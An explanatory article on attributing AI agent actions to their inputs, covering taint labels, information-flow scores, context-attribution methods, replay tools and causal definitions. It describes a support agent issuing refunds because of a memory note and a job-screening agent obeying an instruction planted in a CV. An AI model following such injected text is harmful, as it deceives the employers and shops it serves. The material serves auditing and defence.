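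The comparison with FIDES is less impressive than it looks, because the FIDES baseline scored lower than a system that flagged all 400 scenarios would have. Such a system would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.667. The baseline scored lower because it missed many flows. It raised no alarms on four frameworks and found only 5 of the 30 flows that crossed sessions or agents. The benchmark therefore doesn't compare NeuroTaint with the pure join rule, which would have flagged too much rather than too little.

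NeuroTaint's false alarms are also concentrated in one group of 14 scenarios, where the tool request resembled a source on the same topic but did not come from it. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14, while the FIDES baseline wrongly flagged nine. Across all 200 scenarios with no real flow, NeuroTaint raised only 16 false alarms.

These 14 cases may be the most relevant ones for an auditor, although the sample is small and Cai and colleagues regard them as borderline. An agent that handles a late parcel reads several texts about late parcels, and many of its actions will resemble more than one of them.

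Recall also depends on which model runs the scenarios. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models stop some attacks before they reach a sink. The benchmark labels each scenario by how its designers expected the data to flow, so a flow that the model prevented can still count as a miss. This makes recall a poor estimate of how often NeuroTaint would miss a real influence in a new agent.

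### Measuring influence in bits

A label records whether an input could have influenced an output, but not how much. Quantitative information flow, an older branch of security research, measures this influence in bits, as the amount someone could learn about the input by observing the output. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models.

A model represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Štorek and colleagues consider what would happen if they added a little random noise to the embeddings of one span of text. The more the noise would change the probabilities of the next token, the more the output reveals about that span, and the higher the span's score.

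Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so they use an approximation:

**GIF = ½ log₂ det(I + τM), where M = JᵀWᵀFWJ**

Here τ is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The other terms describe how a small change to the span passes through the model:

- **J**, the Jacobian, gives the resulting change in the model's final internal state.
- **W** converts that change into changes in the scores of possible next tokens.
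- **F** weights those changes by how much they alter the token probabilities.

The symbol ᵀ marks a transposed matrix, and the determinant, det, combines the effects of noise in every direction. The score equals half the sum of log₂(1 + τλᵢ), where each λᵢ is the strength of the effect in one independent direction. These λᵢ are unrelated to the tolerance λ above. If noise has no effect in any direction, every λᵢ is 0 and the span's score is 0 bits.

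Štorek and colleagues proved that the true information flow is at most the GIF score plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The proof assumes that the model responds almost linearly to very small changes in the span, and the Lean check does not show whether a particular deployed model satisfies this assumption.

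The theorem's guarantee is local, meaning it covers only very small changes to the text the model received. Deleting the memory note or rewriting the policy would be a large change, so the theorem doesn't cover either.

This can matter a great deal when a model is confident. If the effect on the token scores stays the same, a small-noise score for a choice between "refund" and "no refund" is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a refund. This factor is 0.09 when p is 90%, but only about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. A note that made the agent almost certain to issue a refund could therefore have a score close to zero, because a slight change to the note would no longer affect the outcome, even though deleting the note might reverse the decision.

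Štorek and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that screens job applicants. Its instructions require five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript experience, but the CV also contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF attributes 82 bits to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the context, whereas the join rule would have marked all three alike.

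The order of these scores is easier to interpret than their size. The theorem covers one output token, and a token chosen from 131,072 possibilities can carry at most 17 bits. The 82 bits presumably cover many tokens, but Štorek and colleagues don't explain how they combined them. Their system uses GIF mainly to rank parts of the input.

It shows the highest-ranked spans to a second language model, which decides whether to allow the agent's action. On two benchmarks of agents under attack, showing only the top span used 63–73% fewer tokens than showing the whole trajectory, and detection was about as good or better. The saving was only 19–24% on a privacy benchmark, where trajectories were shorter.

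The results show that GIF can find planted instructions or private information in runs that went wrong. They don't show that its scores measure influence accurately, because none of these benchmarks records which inputs actually influenced each action.

GIF needs access to a model's internal numbers, which users of commercial models rarely have. Štorek and colleagues therefore tried using a model with 0.6 billion parameters to score the inputs of much larger models, including one 200 times its size. Scoring with the small model instead of the original changed the F1 of the final decisions by at most 0.7 percentage points.

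This makes GIF far more practical for monitoring but harder to use as evidence. The small model didn't take the action, so its scores show which text tends to influence language models in general. An auditor would need further evidence to know what influenced this particular agent.

### Missing an influence or listing too many

The join rule lists every input that could have reached an action, as long as the labels are complete and stay attached each time data moves into memory. In a long run, that list may be too long to help. More precise methods produce a shorter list, but the auditor can't tell from it whether the real cause is missing.

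Which of these errors matters more depends on what the auditor wants to establish. If the carrier wants to show that its data played no part in a refund, the data's absence from a complete conservative label is strong evidence. Absence from a short list produced by NeuroTaint or GIF is much weaker evidence, because either method may have missed the data. If someone wants to show that an input did have an influence, its presence in a conservative label proves very little, since almost every input appears there. A high rank from a more precise method at least gives an investigator a reason to look closer.

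A developer searching for the cause of the refund can usually tolerate a few innocent inputs on the list, because checking each one only takes some time. Leaving out the memory note would be worse. It is safer to treat the conservative label as the full list of possible causes and use a precise method to decide which to examine first. The developer can then test the most likely causes by removing them and rerunning the agent.

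## Context attribution: how much each input changed an action

If an agent issued a refund with a note from its memory in context, deleting the note and rerunning the agent shows whether the refund depended on it. Context attribution applies the same test to every part of the context and scores each part by how much it changed the output. The most direct method is to delete one input at a time. Most other methods estimate similar scores with fewer runs of the model.

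### The leave-one-out score

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely a recorded output was. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of an input as

**log P(output | full context) − log P(output | context without the input)**

For the refund case, suppose that the effects are less clear-cut than in the earlier reruns. The customer's message stays in place. With natural logarithms and invented probabilities, the scores are:

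| Input removed | Chance of a refund | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – |
| Memory note | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| Tracking result | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Policy | 0.90 | −0.12 |

A positive score means that the input made the refund more likely. The note made it eight times as likely, and the tracking result made it a third more likely. The policy's score is negative because the refund would have been more likely without it. The policy had the right effect on the agent, but the effect was too weak to prevent the refund.

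A score near zero means that deleting the input made little difference, but the input may still be relevant. For example, these methods tend to give low scores to text that repeats what the model learned in training, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*.

The logarithmic score is also asymmetric. No probability can exceed 1, so the policy's score could not have been lower than −0.22, even if the agent had been certain to issue the refund without the policy. Positive scores have no such limit. An input that raises the chance of an action from 0.02% to 0.2% scores 2.30, more than the note did, although the action remains very unlikely. Reporting both probabilities with the score is therefore safer.

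The ranking also depends on which part of the output the auditor measures. The scores above cover only the decision to issue a refund. Suppose that, after choosing the refund tool, the agent writes "9 days late" with probability 0.90 if it has the tracking result and 0.001 if it doesn't. The tracking result scores 6.80 for those words. Scores for successive parts of an output add up, so its score for the decision and the reason together is 7.09. It therefore ranks far above the note when both parts are measured, although the note mattered more to the decision alone.

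### Random deletions

Leave-one-out needs one forward pass (one run of the model over the text) for each input, plus one for the full context. This takes a lot of computation when an agent has read hundreds of documents. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel made it more than 300 times faster by reusing calculations, testing whole paragraphs before individual sentences, and using a smaller model from the same family.

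The term "context attribution" comes from *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method that deletes many parts at once:

1. Divide the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Keep or delete each part at random, and calculate how probable the original output is given what remains.
3. Repeat this with other random selections, at least 32 times in their tests.
4. Convert each probability p into its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
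5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which parts were present. The weight on each part is its score.

The fitting step favours solutions where most weights are exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few parts of the context. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 random deletions were enough, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 99 passes.

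Logits also give a fairer measure of the policy's effect. If the auditor deletes one input at a time but measures the change in logits, the note scores 3.58, the tracking result 0.98 and the policy −0.81. The policy's effect is now almost as large in magnitude as the tracking result's.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues checked the scores by deleting the highest-scoring parts of the context and measuring how far the probability of the output fell. On summarisation and question-answering tasks, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives they tried. However, a linear model can only add up separate effects, so it could not represent a case where the note led to a refund only when the agent also knew that the parcel was late. Each random deletion also removes about half of the context, so the weights partly reflect how the agent behaves in situations it would never meet in practice.

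### Attention weights

For each new token, each of the many attention heads in a transformer language model gives the earlier tokens weights that control how much information it takes from them. These weights can be a misleading record of influence. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) review the evidence in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, and that it was often possible to change the weights without much effect on the output. In the same year, Serrano and Smith found that gradients predicted the effect of removing an attention weight better than the weight itself did.

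Results were similar in the ContextCite tests, where average attention did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. An auditor would have to run deletion tests on a new model to find out whether average attention works well on it.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's method, AT2, uses deletions of inputs to learn a coefficient for how much to rely on each attention head. To score an input, it multiplies the attention the input receives from each head by that head's coefficient and adds up the results. They trained the coefficients on 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, which took about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring the inputs to a new output takes less than half the time of one forward pass. ContextCite, at 32 passes per output, would use as many passes as the training after about 2,000 outputs, so AT2 takes less computation overall when there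 are more outputs than that.

AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a separate linear model for each output with many deletions. It can also score a model's own reasoning text as an input to its final answer, which is useful for agents because they often reason before they act. But the coefficients are specific to one model, so switching models means training them again. The tests used models with no more than about 8 billion parameters and tasks such as answering questions, none of which involved calling tools.

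### Gradients and sketches

A gradient measures how fast the probability of an output changes as the numbers that represent a token change. Computing the gradients for all tokens takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which starts from the output. Researchers often display the results as a saliency map, which highlights the tokens with the largest gradients.

Gradients take little compute, but *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) warns that they can be unreliable for estimating causal effects. Like GIF, they measure only the effect of tiny changes to the input. The size of a gradient also doesn't show whether an input made the action more or less likely.

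Integrated gradients, a common refinement, combines gradients from several points between a neutral input and the real one. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated-gradients scores with the effects of deletion in two small open models. In a sample of ten responses per model, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens had scores so low that noise could easily obscure them.

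In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues published *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, which uses more than the gradient and proves a limit on the error. They give each input a number from 0, where the input is fully present, to 1, where the model's attention can't reach it. Setting one input's number to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the leave-one-out result for that input.

A Taylor series can predict this result from derivatives measured with every dial at 0. Its first-order term uses the gradient, and the later terms correct for how an input's effect changes as its dial turns. With 1,000 inputs, the third-order term has a billion coefficients, so the method estimates the terms it needs from derivatives along random combinations of the dials, called sketches. For the few inputs with the least certain estimates, it runs the actual deletion instead.

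With 99% probability, every estimate has an error at most proportional to ε after a number of model evaluations proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many evaluations, but adding inputs to a long context doesn't increase the number needed. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

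The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which requires the terms of the series to shrink quickly. In the only test so far, Liaw and colleagues used a model with 1 billion parameters and a prompt with 12 short paragraphs, one of which contained the answer to a question. The four terms they measured did shrink, but they describe the experiments as a proof of concept and note that testing all 12 paragraphs directly may be faster. It is unclear whether stability also holds for a large agent model with a long context.

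The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Model calls for one output | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per input, plus one | Probability of a given output |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | Probability of a given output |
| AT2 | Less than half a pass, after about 64,000 for training | Internal attention data |
| Gradients | One forward, one backward | The model's weights |
| Sketching | Depends on the accuracy required, not the number of inputs | The model's weights, to compute derivatives |

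### Different questions about one action

The tracking result ranks first for the whole refund call but second for the decision to issue the refund. Both rankings are correct because the call includes both the decision and a stated reason, which have different sources.

Liu and colleagues built A3Bench, a benchmark of 1,396 audit questions, around this problem. Its agent runs come from two existing agent benchmarks, τ²-bench and AgentDojo. Each question has one correct source, the step or policy clause where the relevant basis for the action first appeared. Most also have a chain of later steps that carried this basis to the action. The typical run has 23 steps before the action, and 19 of them are irrelevant to the question.

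They also developed an attribution method that takes the question into account. It uses a small open model in place of the agent's own model:

1. It turns the question into an alternative action. For a question about the stated reason, the alternative would be to proceed without committing to that reason.
2. It shows the small model the run up to the action and asks it to choose between the real action and the alternative. It does this twice, with the options in both orders.
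3. A backward pass measures how sensitive this choice is to each earlier token.
4. Tokens similar to the wording of the question get a higher score.
5. It combines the token scores into a score for each step and ranks the steps.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. On the same small models, leave-one-out needed about 41 forward passes per question and ContextCite used 64.

The complete system runs the method on three small models. If all three rank the same step first, that step is the answer. Otherwise, a fourth small model chooses from their top candidates. The system found the correct source for 64.5% of 1,041 questions about agents running GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.4%, the highest of the frontier models that Liu and colleagues prompted to answer the questions directly.

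The 95% confidence intervals for these two results overlap, and stronger models than Claude Sonnet 4.6 are now available. The system does have a practical advantage, because it took about 7 seconds per question and Sonnet took 14. The overall scores also conceal large differences between the four kinds of question:

| Kind of question | What the auditor wants to find | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
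|---|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | The rule that governed the action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Parameter provenance | The origin of a value in the action | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Failure propagation | The earlier failure behind the action | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | The text that led to an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |

In most of its errors on questions about the origin of a value, the system chose a later mention of the value. In one run, an agent looked up a customer's old order, found a ZIP code there, and used it to change the address on another order and then to update the customer's account. The system chose the first use of the ZIP code as the source and missed the lookup. An auditor who relied on this answer might never check whether the old order was correct.

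Liu and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the question changes the ranking. In 40 runs, they kept the run and the action fixed and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the correct source, so a perfect score is 1. The score was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague question about the source of the action, and 0.36 with a question of a different kind. When they compared that last ranking with the correct source for the new question instead, the score was 0.70, so changing the question had led the method to a different source.

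Even a precise question can have more than one reasonable answer. GPT-5.6 drafted the answers and human reviewers checked them. The reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions, each time because a different source was also plausible.

### The visible basis of an action

A3Bench's answers describe the visible basis of an action, meaning the text in the record that established the rule, value or event in question, and not what happened inside the model. In the version of the refund case where the parcel is 16 days late, the correct answer to a question about policy would be the 14-day rule, even though the agent acted because of the note.

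Defining the answers this way makes sense because people can find the visible basis by reading the run, but they have no comparable way to label the internal computation of GPT-4.1, whose weights are not public.

One of Liu and colleagues' results shows how much the sources a benchmark marks as correct can differ from the inputs that influenced the model. For a subset of runs by an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, they could apply their method to the model that had taken the actions. Some other models ranked the correct sources higher than Qwen3.5-9B did, although they were worse at reproducing its actions. If the benchmark measured what influenced Qwen3.5-9B, the model's own gradients should have had an advantage.

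A3Bench tested leave-one-out on small substitute models and compared its rankings with answers about the visible basis, so its weaker results there don't show that it measures dependence poorly. A3Bench is more useful for judging how quickly a method can direct an auditor to the relevant part of a long record.

### What a replay requires

The auditor has to run the same agent again to find out what its decision depended on. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for doing this and illustrates it with a support agent that issues a refund because of an instruction planted in a message. The tool restores the exact state before a chosen step, including the standing instructions, tool descriptions and message history. It then changes something, or lets the agent decide again with nothing changed, and runs the rest of the task many times.

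The auditor needs the same version of the model that took the action. If the vendor has since updated or withdrawn it, a rerun shows only how a different model responds to the memory note.

Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities that leave-one-out needs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families for this reason. With such services, the auditor also has to rerun the agent repeatedly and count how often it issues a refund. If the refund rate is 0.80 with the note and 0.10 without it, ten reruns of each would usually be enough to reveal the note's effect. The policy's effect is much harder to detect. Even with 100 reruns with the policy and 100 without it, the difference between 0.80 and 0.90 is only about twice its standard error.

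Shah explains that hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even with deliberate randomness turned off, partly because rounding errors depend on how many requests the server processes together. The tool therefore reports how often a replay matches the original action.

Finally, the context must be complete, including the exact tool results. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a rerun that uses saved tool results from one that calls live tools whose data may have changed. If the shop repeated the tracking lookup a week later, it might show that the parcel had arrived. The refund tool also needs a harmless stand-in, or each rerun could pay the customer again.

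Saving the visible text may not be enough to reproduce a run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in a simulated set of apps, without calling a model. Only 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

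Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login token. When the comparison ignored printed text, 66 runs matched without the resets. But a live agent reads that text and might react to it. Some differences did not show at first. In one case, two reconstructions agreed on every output and database row, but the same password-reset request then stored different data in each because their random-number generators were at different points.

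Text the agent wrote itself can also hide an input's influence. Suppose the agent read the note and then wrote in its reasoning that a refund would earn a top rating. If the auditor deletes the note but keeps the reasoning, the agent may still issue the refund, and the note will seem to have had no effect. Restarting from the point where the note entered the context is safer, but then every later decision can change as well.

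For the same reason, rerunning from an early, irrelevant step can seem to prevent a bad outcome, because the agent gets another chance at the decision that mattered. Shah's tool therefore looks for the last step at which deciding again significantly changes the outcome. In a simulated three-step run whose second step was decisive, it identified that step. Shah demonstrated it only with mock tools.

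### Using an open model to study a closed one

An auditor who can't see inside the agent's model may be able to use an open model as a proxy. This works best when both models belong to the same family. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel compared leave-one-out scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those from smaller Llama models for the same outputs. The correlation was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model. However, a company that sells a closed model may not publish a smaller model from the same family.

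Chlenski and colleagues tested whether a model from one family can serve as a proxy for a model from another. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how each model's answer shifted. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's results that another model's results account for. The median r² was 0.72 for the answers but 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.40 for those effects between open and closed models. Two models can therefore give the same answer while relying on different sentences.

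Agreement between models can also be misleading. The open models had very similar attention patterns, with a median r² of about 0.9, but those patterns accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the effects of deletion. An auditor who found the same pattern in three open models might conclude that a closed model used the text in the same way, even though the pattern was a poor guide to influence.

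Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) describe attribution for models that return only text as largely unexplored. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, they train a small network on a model's past prompts and responses to learn which prompt sentences go with which output sentences. Once trained, the network needs no further access to the model. Its scores reflect patterns across many past responses, so they can't establish what changed one particular action.

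A proxy is most useful for drawing up a shortlist to test on the real agent. In Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's tests, the ten passages scored highest by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model included 85% of those that strongly influenced the 70-billion-parameter one. Testing ten passages with 100 reruns each would take 1,000 runs, plus 100 with the full context, while testing every passage in a 300-passage context would take 30,000. The shortlist would still miss about one in seven of the influential passages, and probably more if the proxy came from a different model family.

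## Cases where influence is hard to assign

Deleting an input and rerunning the agent can mislead even an auditor who has the exact model, a complete log and unlimited reruns. If either of two inputs is enough to trigger the refund, as with Dana Reed's two income records, deleting only one changes nothing. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks rely on this kind of test and systematically miss causes that have a duplicate. Audits of an agent's inputs face the same problem, and several others that philosophers and computer scientists have studied for decades.

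### Two copies of the same note

Suppose the shop's agent saved its note about ratings twice, so its context contains two identical notes. Deleting either note alone leaves the chance of a refund at 0.80, but deleting both lowers it to 0.10. Each note therefore has a leave-one-out score of zero, although together they account for most of the refunds. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more than one cause was enough to produce it.

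Deleting both notes at once shows their joint effect, but the auditor still has to decide how to divide it between them. One way is to use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game. It averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Whichever note is added first raises the chance of a refund by 0.70, and the other adds nothing. Each note comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.35. ContextCite, which deletes inputs at random, would also split the effect about equally.

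This answer assumes that the shares should add up to the total effect, that identical inputs should get equal shares and that every order matters equally. Each copy's share also shrinks as more copies are added. With three copies, each would get 0.23, so a report that listed them separately might rank every copy below a less important input.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead base an input's degree of responsibility on how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on that input. If the smallest number of changes is k, the degree is 1/(k + 1). When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote was decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1. In the refund case, the auditor must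 delete one note before the refund depends on the other, so each note has a degree of 1/2.

The definition requires a yes-or-no outcome, so the auditor has to decide that a 0.80 chance counts as a refund and a 0.10 chance doesn't, and the size of the effect then makes no difference. The degrees also don't add up to a fixed total. They sum to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. Despite its name, the measure applies to any event and doesn't settle who is morally responsible. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the other actions open to them.

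*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) applies the same measure to databases. In the lender's query, Dana Reed's applicant record would have a degree of 1 and each verified income record a degree of 1/2. The paper's example is a search for the genres of films by directors named Burton, which unexpectedly returns musicals. Of the ten records that contributed to that answer, the film "Sweeney Todd" and three directors named Burton share the top score of 1/3, so the user can quickly see that the search matched David and Humphrey Burton as well as Tim.

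### A score that ignores repetition

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, have a different concern, which is that repeating a text might make it seem more important than it is. Their score, RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), starts from how much an input reveals about the output that the other inputs don't already reveal. Information theorists call this conditional mutual information:

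**I(input; output | all other inputs)**

RISE divides each input's result by the total for all inputs, so the scores normally add up to 1.

If an agent has two copies of a note, each scores zero because the other contains the same information. Sengupta and colleagues prove this, but it conflicts with the example that opens their paper, in which two people give someone the same directions to a café and the first is supposed to get most of the credit. It also conflicts with their claim that adding a redundant input leaves the scores of existing inputs unchanged. If the shop's agent saves a second copy of its note, the original's score falls to zero.

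RISE would therefore miss the duplicate notes, as leave-one-out does, unless the auditor scored them as a group. It is better suited to deciding which inputs to remove from a crowded context, where what matters is whether deleting one copy would lose information.

The test results are mixed. Sengupta and colleagues repeated, paraphrased and reordered parts of prompts in ways that left the model's answer unchanged. They then measured how much credit each method spread across duplicates, and how well its ranking of the inputs held up:

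| Method | Credit spread across duplicates (lower is better) | Stability of ranking (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Deletion | 0.73 | 0.81 |

RISE handled duplicates better than deletion did but worse than attention did, and its rankings were the least stable. Sengupta and colleagues say lower stability is expected because RISE is designed to move credit away from copies. But their breakdown by type of change gives RISE a spread of only 0.06 to 0.10 and a stability of about 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with the main results. In another test, on 30 examples with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out had the same average score, and both did much better than attention.

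RISE does avoid one weakness of deletion. In one example, deletion gave 92% of the credit to the user's question, because the model can't answer a question it hasn't received. RISE gave the question almost none and divided the credit among the instructions and the supporting passages. RISE's result may help an auditor who already knows the agent was replying to a customer, but it hides that the refund depended on the customer's message.

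RISE also doesn't show the direction of an input's influence. Mutual information is never negative, so the score can't show that the policy counted against the refund. The score is also an average over many prompts, so it is weak evidence about one particular action.

### A backup that would have acted

Now suppose there is only one note, but the shop's mailbox contains an email from a manager asking for refunds on all late parcels. The agent checks the mailbox only if it hasn't already settled a case. In the actual run, it read the note, issued the refund and never opened the email. If the auditor deletes the note, the agent opens the email and issues the refund anyway. In this kind of case, which philosophers call pre-emption, the note's leave-one-out score is zero even though the note led to the refund.

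Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, propose a definition of an "actual cause" that handles such cases. They describe a situation using variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. For the refund, these could be:

- **N** is 1 if the note is in the context.
- **E** is 1 if the email is in the mailbox.
- **O** is 1 if the agent opens the email, which happens only when E is 1 and N is 0.
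- **R** is 1 if the agent issues a refund, which happens when N or O is 1.

In the actual run, N, E and R were 1 and O was 0. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a way to set some of the other variables so that the outcome depends on the event. While the event is in place, the outcome must also survive those settings, or any part of them, even if the auditor returns any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
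3. The event includes nothing unnecessary.

The note passes because the refund depends on it when the auditor sets E to 0. The email fails the second condition. The refund depends on the email when N is 0, but if the auditor keeps N at 0 and returns O to its actual value of 0, there is no refund.

This answer depends on including O. Without it, the note and the email would have identical roles in the equations, and both would count as causes. Halpern and Pearl conclude that a model can identify the cause in a case of pre-emption only if it includes a variable that would have differed if the backup had acted. An agent's log often records such a variable, for example which files the agent opened. If the note and the email had both been in the context of a single model call, the log couldn't show whether one had made the other unnecessary.

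Critics object that the definition allows comparisons with situations that are too different from what happened. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses an example from Livengood in which a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. The two votes for the loser are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if the ballot includes a third candidate who gets no votes. The definition then allows a comparison with a case where eight of the winner's supporters choose the third candidate, making the score between those two 9 to 8. If one of the loser's supporters also switched to the third candidate, the winner would be tied.

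Halpern's revision lets the auditor hold other variables only at the values they actually had. The votes for the loser are then no longer causes. The note still is, because deleting it prevents the refund if O stays at 0. But with the duplicate notes, each note is a cause of the refund under Halpern and Pearl's definition, while under Halpern's only the pair is a cause and each note is part of it.

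The revision didn't end the debate. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

The degree of responsibility is also ambiguous here. Chockler and Halpern analyse a case with the same structure, in which two people throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first. By their reasoning, the note's degree of responsibility is 1 if the auditor may consider a scenario in which the note is removed and the agent leaves the email unopened. The degree is 1/2 if the auditor rules out that scenario because the agent always checks the mailbox in unsettled cases.

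Tracing influence backwards one step at a time can cause a related mistake. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an auditor who follows a chain of dependent steps through a log may reach an input that made no difference to the final action. To avoid this, the auditor has to change that input and check whether the final action changes.

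### Inputs that matter only together

Suppose instead that the note recommends refunds for late parcels, and the tracking result shows that this parcel is late. The chance of a refund is 0.80 with both inputs and 0.10 otherwise. Deleting either input lowers the chance by the full 0.70, so adding the two results would count the same effect twice.

The definitions compare as follows:

| Measure | Two copies, either one enough | Two inputs, both needed |
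|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of a refund when one is deleted | 0 each | 0.70 each |
| Shapley share | 0.35 each | 0.35 each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Halpern and Pearl's definition | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern's revision | Only the pair is a cause | Each is a cause |

The Shapley shares are the same in both cases, but the shop would need different fixes. It would have to delete both copies of a duplicate note to prevent the refunds, but changing either input would be enough if the agent needs both. An auditor who saw only the Shapley shares might recommend deleting one copy of the duplicate note, and the refunds would continue.

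The auditor can tell the two cases apart by measuring the refund rate with both inputs, with each one alone and with neither. This requires many runs when there are many inputs. A context with 30 inputs contains 435 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss a note that appears three times. Looking for texts with similar content and deleting them as a group may take fewer runs. Inputs that matter only together are easier to find, because deleting either one has a large effect.

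### What the model already knows

Duplication is harder to study when one copy is in the model's weights. Suppose the shop gives its agent a guide saying that shops often refund late parcels, and the model also learned this in training. Deleting the guide lowers the chance of a refund only from 0.80 to 0.78. The agent may have ignored the guide, or it may have used it in the original run and relied on its training after the deletion. The auditor can't delete the trained copy to find out which.

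Trinh and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They fine-tuned, or further trained, three open models on cybersecurity texts so that the content became in-weight knowledge. When the models answered related multiple-choice questions without any supporting text, one model's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and another's from 53.8% to 96.8%. Their benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 samples. Each combines a question with three passages from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts not used in fine-tuning.

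The tests covered four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the parts that score highest. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the context and the answer, and calculates Shapley values from the similarities.

Fine-tuning changed which passages the methods ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores from the three methods that use the probability of the answer also tended to fall. TracLLM was usually best at finding the passages that the original model needed to answer correctly, but its rankings were among the least stable.

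Trinh and colleagues treat this instability as a failure because they think a passage still contributes to an answer when the model already knows its content. That is one reasonable definition of contribution. But if an auditor wants to know whether the answer depended on the passage, a lower score may be correct, because the model needed the passage less after fine-tuning.

Trinh and colleagues' other test is harder to dismiss. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell which passages the model had already learned, using only questions that the model could answer without context after fine-tuning but not before. Nobody designed the four methods for this, so they added simple rules for converting scores into labels. For two of the methods, they labelled a passage as new if it received at least an equal share of the credit. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with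 50% for guessing. The conversion rules are unlikely to be the main problem, because the results were also close to chance on the two models where they tried other cut-offs.

They conclude that deleting text can't separate the two sources, because the model keeps what it learned. In the refund case, a rate of 0.78 without the guide shows that the model's training and the other inputs were enough to produce a refund, but not whether the agent used the guide this time. Fine-tuning is only a substitute for a model's original training, but the auditor of a commercial model would usually be worse off, without a list of the texts the model had learned from.

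### A check the agent never made

Deletion can only test inputs that the agent received. Suppose another agent had already refunded this customer, but this agent never checked the shop's refund history, which would have shown it. No input in the context reveals the mistake, so the auditor has to add the refund history and run the case again. If the chance of a refund falls from 0.80 to 0.02, the missing check influenced the agent's decision.

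Database researchers study a similar problem, why a row is missing from a query's result, under the name why-not provenance. Meliou and colleagues look for records missing from the database that would produce the row if added, alone or with other missing records. In the refund case, the missing row corresponds to the agent's refusal, and the missing record corresponds to the refund history. Degree of responsibility is defined as before, but with additions instead of deletions.

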